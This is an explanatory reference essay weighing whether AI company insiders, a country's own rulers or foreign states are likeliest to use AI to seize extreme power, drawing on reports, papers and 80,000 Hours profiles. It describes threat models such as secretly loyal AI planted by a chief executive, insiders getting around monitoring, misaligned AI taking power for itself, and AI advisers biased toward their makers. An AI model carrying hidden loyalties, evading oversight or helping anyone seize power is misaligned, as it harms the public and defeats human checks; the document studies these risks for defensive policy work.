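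In the scenario, the company insider could probably take power by force, but he never needs to stage a coup. He replaces the president's advisers one by one until he resembles a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan in the emperor's name. Congress and the president keep their titles, but Chinese diplomats negotiate with him before they hold a ceremony with the president. People are prosperous and at peace, though the AI Futures Project warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could bring a harsher police state or even genocide.

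The timing in this story is perhaps the best reason to rank insiders first. The chief executive wins more than a year before the armed forces start to depend on his AI, so his opportunity comes before a president's would have.

Even so, the chief executive gets much of his power from the state. The president removes his competitors for him, and an election brings him into the White House. If the president had kept several AI companies in business, the chief executive would still have had rivals. The story is a better argument that a company leader could end up ruling than that he could do so without the government's help.

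### The four assumptions

The AI Futures Project lists four assumptions behind the story. One is that alignment works, because a chief executive can rule through AI only if it really adopts the goals he gives it. If alignment fails, the AI might eventually take power for itself. Alignment might also be possible but so difficult that it requires a government-led slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks this would make a takeover by a chief executive less likely, because officials would be watching what happened inside the company.

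The story also assumes that an AI's goals are hard to verify, since otherwise somebody would discover the loyalty. Verification might be technically difficult, or the company might fail to run tests that would have worked. If reliable tests existed and companies used them, a secret loyalty would be a poor plan, but an insider could still seize power in other ways. For example, company leaders might openly write their own authority into the rules a model follows, and the employees who noticed might be loyal to them or feel unable to object.

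The AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are in tension, because if nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its developers can be sure they have given it the right ones. Both assumptions could be true if training works reliably but nobody can confirm that it has. The chief executive would then be risking everything on an AI whose loyalty he couldn't check. According to the AI Futures Project, it is fairly common for people at leading AI companies to hold both assumptions, but safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment.

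The third assumption is that one company has a commanding lead. OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead of its American rivals, but AI is improving so quickly that the rivals' systems are too weak to audit OpenBrain's models. If several companies stayed closer together, no single group could easily act against the government and the rest of society, so someone who expects a close race has much less reason to rank insiders first. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 LessWrong post, similarly argues that secret loyalties would be less worrying unless one company pulled far ahead or one plotter compromised every company. But the post also argues that one company is more likely than not to pull ahead, because AI will speed up its own development.

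Finally, the chief executive has to want power. The AI Futures Project leaves readers to judge how dubious this is. The ease of a takeover doesn't matter if no leader of a leading company would attempt one, and there may be so few such leaders that none would. Some founders of these companies took the danger seriously, however. OpenAI's founders discussed it in emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. In one, Ilya Sutskever shared the recipient's worry that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as capable as people at most mental tasks.) Sutskever then argued against a structure that would let the recipient make himself a dictator. The email shows that insiders distrusted one another, which is weaker evidence than proof that any of them wanted to rule.

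Multiplying the probabilities of the four assumptions would understate the danger from insiders, because some versions of the insider route don't need all four. The project's guesses at the chance that a chief executive will become dictator, if humans avoid an AI takeover, range from 2 to 20 per cent.

### How close anyone comes to ranking insiders first

The AI Futures Project doesn't rank insiders first. It calls its story one plausible threat among several and warns policymakers not to focus too much on it. It says the US or Chinese head of state could seize power instead, or a small group could do so together.

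*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* comes closer to ranking insiders first. Its author is "most concerned about AI company leadership and state actors", and discusses company leaders first. The author argues that they have direct access to the systems that train models, can get around monitoring, and will keep their jobs longer than almost anyone else at the company as AI replaces staff. But the author worries about state actors for similar reasons, and expects several of them to have people inside the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. If so, foreign governments could share some of the insiders' advantage. The post also covers only secret loyalties, and Forethought had already ranked company leaders first on that route.

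These texts also depend heavily on one another. Kastner's story draws on Forethought's report, and Kastner thanks all three of that report's authors, as well as Banerjee, in the acknowledgements. Banerjee and Aarne cite Kastner's story in their discussion of executives, and the LessWrong post includes thanks to Davidson and Aarne.

Someone could still rank insiders first by arguing that work on the risk they pose would do the most good. The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could stop company insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies, followed by tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works there, including the chief executive. But even if stopping insiders is easier than preventing misalignment, it could still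 be harder than restraining a president, and a government that wanted AI loyal to itself would be a poor overseer.

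## The case for ranking governments first, at home and abroad

Amodei ranks four kinds of actor, and the three above AI companies are all governments. One argument for that order is that a country's own rulers could use AI to escape the limits on their power. The other is that foreign states could use AI to dominate everyone else. These arguments often conflict, because the usual answer to a foreign threat is to give one's own government more control over AI.

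### What rulers start with

A head of state commands an army, appoints officials and decides what the government buys. For now, human soldiers can refuse to help with a self-coup. Davidson said on AXRP that Donald Trump ran into friction with the military when he wanted its help deterring protests.

History also suggests that rulers are the greater danger. Davidson thinks mature democracies are robust against military coups but noticeably less so against self-coups, even without AI. When Filan asked whether weapons manufacturers had ever used their own weapons to stage a coup, Davidson knew of no case. The closest thing to a mercenary coup either could think of was Yevgeny Prigozhin's 2023 march on Moscow, which he abandoned on the way.

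Davidson gave two reasons why arms makers haven't tried to seize power. They need soldiers to use the weapons, and several competing suppliers would have to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles if weapons no longer needed soldiers and one company's AI designed most of them. The historical record may therefore be a poor guide to a world where machines do the fighting, but anyone who gives it much weight will rank rulers well above companies.

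AI could also make self-coups easier. So far they have been long and risky struggles. In Venezuela, by Davidson's account, opponents briefly jailed the head of state, who got out, won re-election and became an autocrat. A leader with much better AI than the opposition could outmanoeuvre them at every stage. Leaders would also have less need for an ideology to persuade human supporters to back each new step. In Ghana, soldiers who took power eventually handed it back to a more democratic government because so many people were dissatisfied. Davidson suggested that a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace those people instead.

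### Taking power by lawful steps

In Davidson's example of a self-coup, tension rises between the United States and China, and the United States rushes AI into its armed forces. The president says that military AI will of course obey the commander-in-chief, and that drones have never checked whether an order was legal before following it. Critics object that this would let the president stage a coup. But the president has many supporters and a record of punishing opponents, and so gets the policy through.

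The coup might not happen on any particular day. The president ignores one limit, then another. When protesters gather, the drones disperse them, which human soldiers might have refused to do. AI replaces the officials who won't cooperate, and people who openly resist may go to jail. Davidson expects the president to use no more force than necessary, since it helps if people still see the government as legitimate.

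Filan wondered why opponents wouldn't use their own AI to stop this. They couldn't if the president's AI were far better, but Davidson's example works even if their AI is just as good. They can't install their software on robots that the government controls. If an automated agency has the legal authority to make a decision, opponents can use their AI to criticise the decision but not to overrule it. They could break the law and sabotage the robots. But the president's position is at least arguably lawful, so at some point, as Filan said, the people resisting would be the ones staging a coup.

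Filan also mentioned unitary executive theory, a prominent legal theory under which the president personally controls the whole executive branch. He thought the Supreme Court's tendency to follow the text of the law more than its authors' intentions might increase the danger.

When a government automates its army, somebody decides, perhaps without realising it, which side the machines will take in a constitutional crisis. Davidson and Filan discussed what an automated army should do if California illegally declared independence with broad public support. Davidson had no settled answer, but suggested that AI systems might follow their best prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, judges who wanted a coup could order one.

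Rulers will be well placed to settle such questions in their own favour, especially where the legislature is weak or frightened.

### Autocracies

Davidson thinks countries such as China and Russia are at "very large risk" of a self-coup in the long run, because their rulers have already completed half or more of the steps. He concedes that "coup" is an odd word for this, since in China it might only cement the existing system. Even so, loyal AI would free an autocrat from the threat that generals and senior officials still pose.

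Davidson found few good remedies. He was wary of one country intervening in another's affairs. Companies could refuse to sell AI to autocracies, or sell them systems that wouldn't help centralise power. But such limits would be hard to design, because a government can divide building a surveillance state into many narrow tasks. He also worried that refusing to sell would only delay the problem, because China would eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies. The remaining hope was that people who still had some power in these countries would see the danger early and outmanoeuvre the ruler.

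Autocratic rulers will probably be the first people AI helps to take or entrench absolute power, because there are dozens of them and they face less resistance than a president or a chief executive. But this doesn't imply that an American president is more dangerous than an American chief executive. It also leaves open which route would do the most harm, since people living under a dictator have less freedom to lose, and a coup in a country that leads in AI may matter more to everyone else.

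### A single national project

In a democracy, the balance of power between government and company leaders depends partly on who controls AI development. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI. If such a project absorbed the leading companies, their chief executives would lose much of their independent power to government officials.

The government might not have to nationalise anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A president might use it to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train the most advanced models. It is disputed whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

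*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines the consequences of merging Western AGI projects into one. Rival companies have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a motive to expose it, and a merger would remove those rivals. The single project could also keep its best models to itself, because it would face no competitive pressure to sell them. And it would probably work more closely with the government than several projects could, because the president has limited time to divide among them.

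A merger would therefore weaken most company leaders but create one job with more power than any of them had. Whoever held it would have an insider's access and an official's authority, like Reeves in Forethought's later story. A president who could appoint and dismiss that person would gain even more power. If Hadshar and Davidson are right, merging the companies would shift some of the danger from the insider route to the state-led route and probably increase the total.

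Their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power, but they were very uncertain. A single Western project might be more careful because it would have no Western competitors to race against, but regulation could also slow a race between several companies, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. Pooling America's chips might also lengthen its lead over China and give it more time to pause before AI became dangerous, but China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan.

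The effect on security is also unclear. Spies would find it harder to break into a single project but would have more reason to try. Hadshar and Davidson thought centralising was more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has ample resources and would have an even stronger motive.

Their conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and noted that many people put it higher. Someone who thought it was 50 per cent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship if a single project made an AI takeover much less likely.

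Careful design could limit the project's power. For example, the project could do only the first stage of training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. But the project would share its models only because of a policy, which the government could reverse, whereas private companies sell theirs because they need to compete. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed likely to stop a centralised project from ignoring its limits once it became very powerful.

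Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise and leaves concentration of power outside the report's scope, but advises planning for an "internal coup" by people within the project and suggests responding with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. These responses might work against the project's director, but they would be little use against a president who commanded the military, or if the military already relied on the project's AI.

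The main safeguard in the proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. It could block the training of larger models or their use inside the project, and the most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. One precedent is the board that oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. But the AI board would judge only whether a system was technically safe. It would have no say in how the government used a safe system, even if a president used it to stage a coup.

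Another option is to share control among several countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, and argues that it could be less prone to misuse than a project run by big technology companies or one country. This might make it harder for a single president to take over. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which could be too slow.

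Control matters most if AI improves very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that an intelligence explosion could leave the first project to build AGI free to determine what happens to the world. The project could choose to release its models to everyone or hand them to political leaders. In a private company, the chief executive would probably make that choice, while in a government project, political leaders might already have the models and would have to choose whether to give power away. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also warns against a single project reaching AGI first, though it accepts that this may be inevitable or even the best available option.

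### A rival state with better AI

Much of the support for a national project comes from fear of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI investment fund (Fortune, 2025), made the best-known argument in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought China could still win the race and that the survival of the free world was at stake.

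Aschenbrenner also thought American companies were far too careless with their secrets. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He expected superintelligence to become the United States' most important national defence project.

He did compare a rival state with private companies. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, he feared that if China built superintelligence first, it might establish a stable totalitarian regime worldwide. He predicted that the US government would nationalise AI research, partly to prevent theft and partly to stop unconstrained private actors from becoming the most powerful people in the world. So he saw company leaders as a serious threat, but one the government could remove by taking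 over their work, while dealing with China would require the United States to build superintelligence first.

This implies that the foreign route deserves more worry than the insider route, though Aschenbrenner's argument was mainly about winning the race, not ranking threats. His argument also relies on the US government to protect people from both. Nationalisation could make things worse if the president is the danger. By late 2026 the United States had not nationalised its leading AI companies, although Aschenbrenner had allowed a few years for governments to recognise what was coming. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, interprets his forecasts as converging on a single event that would determine whether liberal democracy and the Chinese Communist Party survived.

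Nine months after *Situational Awareness*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the same danger seriously but argued against trying to win such a race. Hendrycks was the lead author of the 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to building superintelligence threatens every other state. It could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which might leave its rivals at its mercy. Those rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it.

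The paper distinguishes two degrees of dominance. In the lesser one, a state gains weapons that let it subdue its enemies without overcoming their nuclear deterrents, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. In the greater one, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, other states' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. AI might, for example, locate every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make a working missile defence system. The state could then do as it liked with its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues compare its advantage to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs.

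### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would act before this happened. The rivals could begin by spying on the AI project, then use hackers or compromised employees to secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, they could openly attack the datacentre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, then attack the building itself. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

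A state would struggle to protect its project from these threats. Building a datacentre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building one above ground and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. A state that tries to dominate the world should therefore expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear powers from attacking each other, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

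The paper recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build large datacentres far from cities, and allow inspections, to stop sabotage from turning into war. AI inspectors might check whether a site was breaking agreed limits without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites could easily spot it, rivals could attack it, and China would not wait for it to succeed.

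If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about deterrence, the foreign route could be extremely severe but fairly unlikely, because any state that attempted it would probably fail. But deterrence works only if rivals can tell how far a project has got. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies would be easy. Stix and colleagues, however, warn that a company could make huge advances through better software alone. In that case there may be no new datacentre to see, and foreign spies may have to break into the company's systems to notice.

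Deterrence also does little to protect people from their own rulers. Foreign governments would have much less reason to sabotage a president who wanted absolute power only at home, and a self-coup might be possible with AI far short of superintelligence. The paper considers threats to national security from rival states, from terrorists and other rogue actors, and from AI systems that escape control, but not from a country's own leaders. It mentions that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, but doesn't compare this danger with foreign domination.

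### Using a foreign threat to justify power at home

A real foreign threat can still help a ruler gain power. In Davidson's example, tension with China allows the president to rush obedient AI into the army. A national AI project would have a similar justification. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that had centralised AI development to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down later, even with a comfortable lead.

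Governments can also misjudge their rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, some people called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends.

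People who build AI have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress, because that justifies going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends that a separate body assess foreign projects, perhaps an office in the Department of Defense. That would remove one conflict of interest, but an office there would still answer to the president, who might also benefit from exaggeration.

Fear of a rival can also make governments accept risks they would otherwise reject. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might accept at least a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind. Those officials might be equally willing to accept a greater risk of dictatorship at home.

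Governments can accept all of this and still take foreign threats seriously. Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that preventing autocracies from using AI to dominate the world should be a key priority for the United States. A foreign threat may justify building military robots quickly or guarding a company's models more closely, but it is a poor reason to make the robots obey one person, because robots that refuse unlawful orders could still fight a foreign army.

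### Which texts compare the routes

These texts are weaker evidence for a ranking than their subjects might suggest, because several were not written to compare the three routes.

| Source | Main concern | Comparison between routes |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson on AXRP | Coups by rulers, soldiers and companies | Compares presidents with company leaders, and autocracies with democracies |
| Forethought, 2024 | Whether to merge Western AI projects | Weighs dictatorship at home against China getting ahead, without settling on an order |
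| Aschenbrenner | Winning a race with China | Treats China as the main threat and private companies as one that nationalisation would remove |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | National security | Covers foreign states, but not coups by company leaders or a country's own rulers |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Making a government project safer | None, though it advises planning for a coup inside the project |
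| Belfield | International institutions for AI | Prefers an allied project to a corporate or national one |

Hadshar and Davidson come closest to weighing the foreign route against the state-led one. They ask whether it would be better if the United States were more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. They call such trade-offs really hard. They tentatively prefer several projects to one, partly because they doubt that merging them would do much to help the United States win.

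The result also depends on how the actors are grouped. A ranking that puts "governments" first may compare the combined risk from presidents, autocrats and foreign powers with the risk from a handful of companies. The combined risk could easily be larger even if the chief executive of an American company were more likely than an American president to seize control of the United States.

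## The case for not ranking the routes

80,000 Hours has published two versions of its profile on this problem. Fenwick organized the short version of April 2025 by who takes power: AI developers, militaries or political leaders. Hadshar organized the much longer version of December 2025 by how power could become concentrated, whether through power grabs, economic forces or epistemic interference (damage to people's ability to understand events and coordinate). Hadshar doesn't rank these processes and reports that experts disagree about which matters most.

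### Three processes instead of three actors

Fenwick's pathways mostly fit under power grabs, the first of Hadshar's processes. Fenwick's version for 80,000 Hours mentions that developers might use systems they keep to themselves to gather enough wealth to take over other centres of power. But Hadshar treats wealth as a separate process, because a sufficiently rich company or country might not need to seize anything. Governments could remain in place but be unable to stop it from doing what it liked.

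In the most extreme case, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. The world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour, roughly half its income, and a lasting monopoly on AI that could do the same work might capture much of that. If the monopolist kept growing faster than everyone else, it could eventually hold more than 99 per cent of all resources. Hadshar thinks this would be difficult because the monopolist would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading.

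Countries are much closer to that starting point than companies are. No country has more than a quarter of world output, so the largest would have to at least double its share. Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, takes in about 0.6 per cent of world output and would have to increase its share about eightyfold. An AI company might do this during an intelligence explosion, but otherwise the process seems to favour states, though Hadshar describes it as open to both.

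Epistemic interference can be deliberate or accidental. Leaders might hide what their AI can do, or events might move too quickly for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, even if nobody meant them to. Lobbyists could tailor a campaign to each member of Congress, offering money and superhuman help at the next election. Hadshar calls this the least studied of the three processes. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing the long version, she adds that the interference might become irreversible fairly early, because people who can't make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too.

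The post also describes disagreements among the experts. Some mostly worry that the chief executive of an AI company will take over the world, and others that a head of state will. A third group worries more about economic forces that could empower a few people who never set out to rule. The experts also disagree about how small a ruling group has to be to cause concern, and some fear unchecked rule even by hundreds or thousands of people. Hadshar calls the profile a "waymarker" and warns readers not to mistake it for a consensus.

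### How the processes reinforce each other

Someone who seizes a government or a leading company can use it to get richer and to control what people hear. Wealth buys political influence, which makes the next seizure of power easier. People who don't understand what is happening can't easily resist it.

All three processes appear in Hadshar's story about Apex AI, an invented company whose executives gradually gain control of a government council. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. When citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger, the advisers, usually built by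 Apex or Paradox, say it serves the national interest. By then, AI companies also provide most of the government's tax revenue. The executives become strong enough to seize the council openly but don't need to.

This story is hard to assign to a single route. Company executives gain the most, which makes it look like an insider takeover. But the government created the council and gave Apex seats on it because it feared China. People in other countries, where economies have stagnated while America's has tripled, experience the result as foreign domination. Anyone watching only for a chief executive's coup would never have seen one. An independent economic forecast might have helped more, and it would have been just as useful if a president or a foreign spy had corrupted the council's models.

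Hadshar described a less dramatic version in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. In it, American elections continue, but the parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best handouts. Voters are getting richer and don't mind much. A small group of oligarchs decides the country's foreign policy, what it invests in, and what its people come to believe.

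If power can become concentrated in this way, asking which actor is the most dangerous may direct attention to the wrong moment, because the eventual rulers might be whoever happened to be in a strong position once the checks had failed. Still, three processes can reinforce each other without being equally important, and one actor may be much better placed than the others to start them. Who the actors are also matters a good deal if Hadshar is right. She told Qureshi that, if she had to pick, she would worry more about powerful people deliberately pursuing control than about structural forces, and that she expects to see such people.

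How the processes rank may also depend on why concentrated power is bad. In her forum post, Hadshar considers the argument that a lone dictator might have peculiar values and never reconsider them, losing most of the future's value. Anyone persuaded by this should worry most about power grabs, because one person is unlikely to end up in charge any other way. Someone who thinks rule by a thousand oligarchs would be just as bad has less reason to rank power grabs first.

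### Power lost without a plot

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve human needs largely because they depend on humans. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of GDP in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the country's GDP. Businesses therefore have to satisfy people as workers and customers. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep people healthy and educated.

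If AI takes over these roles, people might still vote and protest, but governments would have less reason to listen. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that refuses to automate its army falls behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. Suppose machines take most of the jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and shares out the money. People would then depend for their income on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue. Merging the AI companies into one national project could similarly move the danger from company leaders to rulers.

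In the most extreme version of gradual disempowerment, no human has any real influence left. That falls outside extreme power concentration, in which some people still rule. 80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment as a separate problem. But Hadshar notes that the same forces might disempower most people and leave a few in control. Those few might be company owners or officials who never plotted to take power, and a ranking of likely plotters would overlook them.

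In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening, argue about what it meant, and organise against it, and that some of these conflicts would slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by explaining how resistance could fail, though they don't show that it would. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making resistance harder as it became more necessary.

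The same objection applies to Hadshar's account of processes that reinforce each other, although she accepts that power might stay distributed. The objection doesn't make the routes easier to rank, because if social conflict can send events in many directions, as Jedlička argues, it is even harder to say in advance who will end up with the most power.

### The profile on lasting totalitarian rule

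Another 80,000 Hours profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), asks whether a totalitarian government could last for thousands of years. Such a government would have to come to power, dominate at least a large part of the world, and then entrench itself. Foreign enemies, internal resistance and the deaths of leaders have brought down totalitarian regimes in the past. AI could help a regime survive all three by winning wars, finding dissidents, and enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death.

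Clare describes four ways this might happen:

- A totalitarian government gets such a large lead in AI that it can dominate every rival. This is the foreign route.
- A totalitarian government entrenches itself in one large country, perhaps with technology that it bought or stole. This is the state-led route.
- Someone in a democracy, or in a global institution, uses AI to disempower rivals and become a dictator. This is most naturally the state-led route, though the person could be a chief executive.
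- Countries give more power to international institutions to control dangerous technology, and totalitarian leaders capture them. This doesn't fit any of the three routes.

Clare suggests that the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future may be for a totalitarian leader to gain control of one of today's most powerful countries. Clare doesn't compare states with AI companies, so this gives little reason to rank the state-led route first. A profile about regimes will naturally be mostly about states, so the same charity can seem to favour different routes depending on which of its profiles one reads.

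Clare also makes a rough estimate for the next century. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try to achieve it, and a 5 per cent chance that they will succeed:

- 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3 per cent

The profile doesn't divide its estimate among the four scenarios, and any division would be fragile. An earlier version put the risk at about 1 in 30,000, and the current version puts it at about 1 in 330, some ninety times higher. Responding to the earlier version in *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus thought the risk was considerably higher, though he was considering a regime that controlled a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future, which is easier to achieve than controlling the whole world. If the total can change this much, there is little point in arguing over whether one scenario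 accounts for a third of it or a half. A simple ordering might still hold, because new evidence could raise or lower the probability of every scenario together.

Clare also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. Caplan's estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. The estimate varies by a factor of 250 with the number of countries, and Caplan makes no assumption about who governs them. If Caplan is roughly right, preserving a world of many independent states could matter more than identifying the most likely dictator.

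### A framework that leaves the actor open

Stead and Hobbs's 2026 framework divides extreme power concentration into three stages: acquiring power through AI, disempowering most people, and entrenching the result. They list mechanisms for each stage, most of which could serve either a company or a government.

Actors can acquire power by controlling hardware as well as by leading in software. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's products made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A ranking limited to AI developers and governments could miss a chipmaker or a cloud company. A third way to acquire power is to have something that makes widely available AI more useful to you than to others. For example, a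 government with a large secret police force could gain more from ordinary surveillance software than its citizens could.

A single ranking may also be hard to find because whoever leads at one stage could fail at the next. A chief executive may be in the best position to acquire power through AI, while a president, who already has police and prisons, may be in a better position to use it against the public.

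Stead and Hobbs want researchers to use the framework, together with historical cases and current trends, to judge how likely and severe different risks are and then decide where to intervene, so they don't object to ranking itself. Other researchers have begun to cite the framework. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how much language models help users who want to shift power, uses its three stages to define extreme concentration. *PowerBench* also tests whether a model's help depends on the user's nationality, or on whether the user is a person or an AI agent. This lets researchers study differences between actors without first deciding which is the most dangerous.

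### Longview's twelve areas

Researchers can put off a ranking more easily than funders, who have to decide what to pay for. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, offered grants typically worth $100,000 to $2 million a year, as well as funding for people who wanted to move into the field. Longview named twelve priority areas and said they "aren't in priority order". It said it lacked detailed forecasts of how power could become concentrated, but thought hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly happen within five years.

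Longview didn't sort the areas by actor. The sorting below is this reference's own, based on Longview's descriptions and examples.

| Route mainly addressed | Longview's areas |
|---|---|
| State-led | Oversight of AI in government; preventing misuse of autonomous weapons; protection against mass surveillance |
| Foreign | Building computing power in democracies |
| Insider and foreign | AI integrity and secret loyalties |
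| Insider and state-led | Monitoring the situation; company policies against power concentration; AI that follows the law |
| No particular route | Foundational research; political economy; AI tools for citizens; field-building |

Three areas mainly concern a country's own government, and none concerns company leaders alone. This is poor evidence that Longview worries more about governments, because it didn't set a budget for each area. One large grant for detecting secret loyalties could outweigh several for work on surveillance. Some areas could also go elsewhere in the table. Company policies could fit the government route as well as the insider route, because Longview's first example is a set of limits on what companies supply to governments. Work on autonomous weapons also bears on the foreign route, since an enemy might take control of the weapons.

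Longview Philanthropy did choose between actors in one area, government use of AI, where it planned to focus on democracies because influencing authoritarian governments seemed much less tractable. That choice was about where money would help, and it is compatible with thinking that autocrats are more dangerous. Longview's foundational research area also includes work on which interventions to prioritise, so it was offering to fund some of the analysis that a ranking would require.

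Like Hadshar, Longview does not rank the routes, but this adds little independent support for her approach. Two of the three mechanisms Longview describes, exclusive access and singular loyalties, also appear in Forethought's report, which Hadshar co-wrote. The third, replacing people whose cooperation a ruler needs, is central to her profile.

### Whether funders can do without a ranking

The obvious objection to leaving the routes unranked is that money and attention are limited. A minister who hears that chief executives, presidents and foreign powers are all dangerous, in no particular order, still doesn't know what to do first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for setting priorities, citing an international risk management standard that advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then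 divide their efforts in proportion to the expected harm.

Saeri and colleagues' own study shows how far the field is from doing this for the three routes. They asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks, and the centralisation of power ranked among the five most severe. Because they treated it as a single risk, the result can help a funder choose between power concentration and other problems, but not between presidents and chief executives.

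In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar replies that the field is too poorly mapped for confident priorities. In the long profile, she counts only a few dozen people working on the problem, and as of September 2025 she knew of just one public round of grants, worth $4 million. One reader of her forum post thought she had left out the most important argument about economic dominance, that advanced AI could greatly increase economies of scale and so favour very large organisations. Hadshar doubted that the argument was so important, but admitted she hadn't considered it when she wrote the profile. A ranking made at this stage might therefore leave out a major danger.

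For now, Hadshar favours measures that would help against many actors, such as public information about who is using which AI capabilities and with how much computing power. She would also give legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best AI, so that the executive branch doesn't have it to itself, and give the public better tools for checking facts and forecasting events. Audits for secret loyalties would help too, but she considers them narrower and warns that they might shift the risk from one actor to another.

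Nobody needs to rank the routes to see that a measure is worth taking if it works against all of them. If greater transparency cut the risk from each route by a tenth, it would cut the total risk by about a tenth, whichever route was the largest.

Declining to rank the routes is harder to defend when a measure restrains one actor by strengthening another. Suppose, with invented figures, that tighter government control of AI companies would halve the insider risk but increase the state-led risk by a quarter. If the two outcomes were equally bad, this would reduce the total risk only if the insider risk were more than half as large as the state-led risk. A government can't decide well whether to tighten control without comparing the two risks. Waiting for better research is also a decision, because it leaves company leaders with whatever power they already have.

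A ranking wouldn't settle the matter either. Someone who thought a state-led takeover was one and a half times as likely as an insider takeover should support the tighter control, while someone who thought it was three times as likely should oppose it. Both would rank the state-led route first. Policymakers facing such a choice need a rough idea of how much larger one risk is than the other, which is harder to provide than a ranking.

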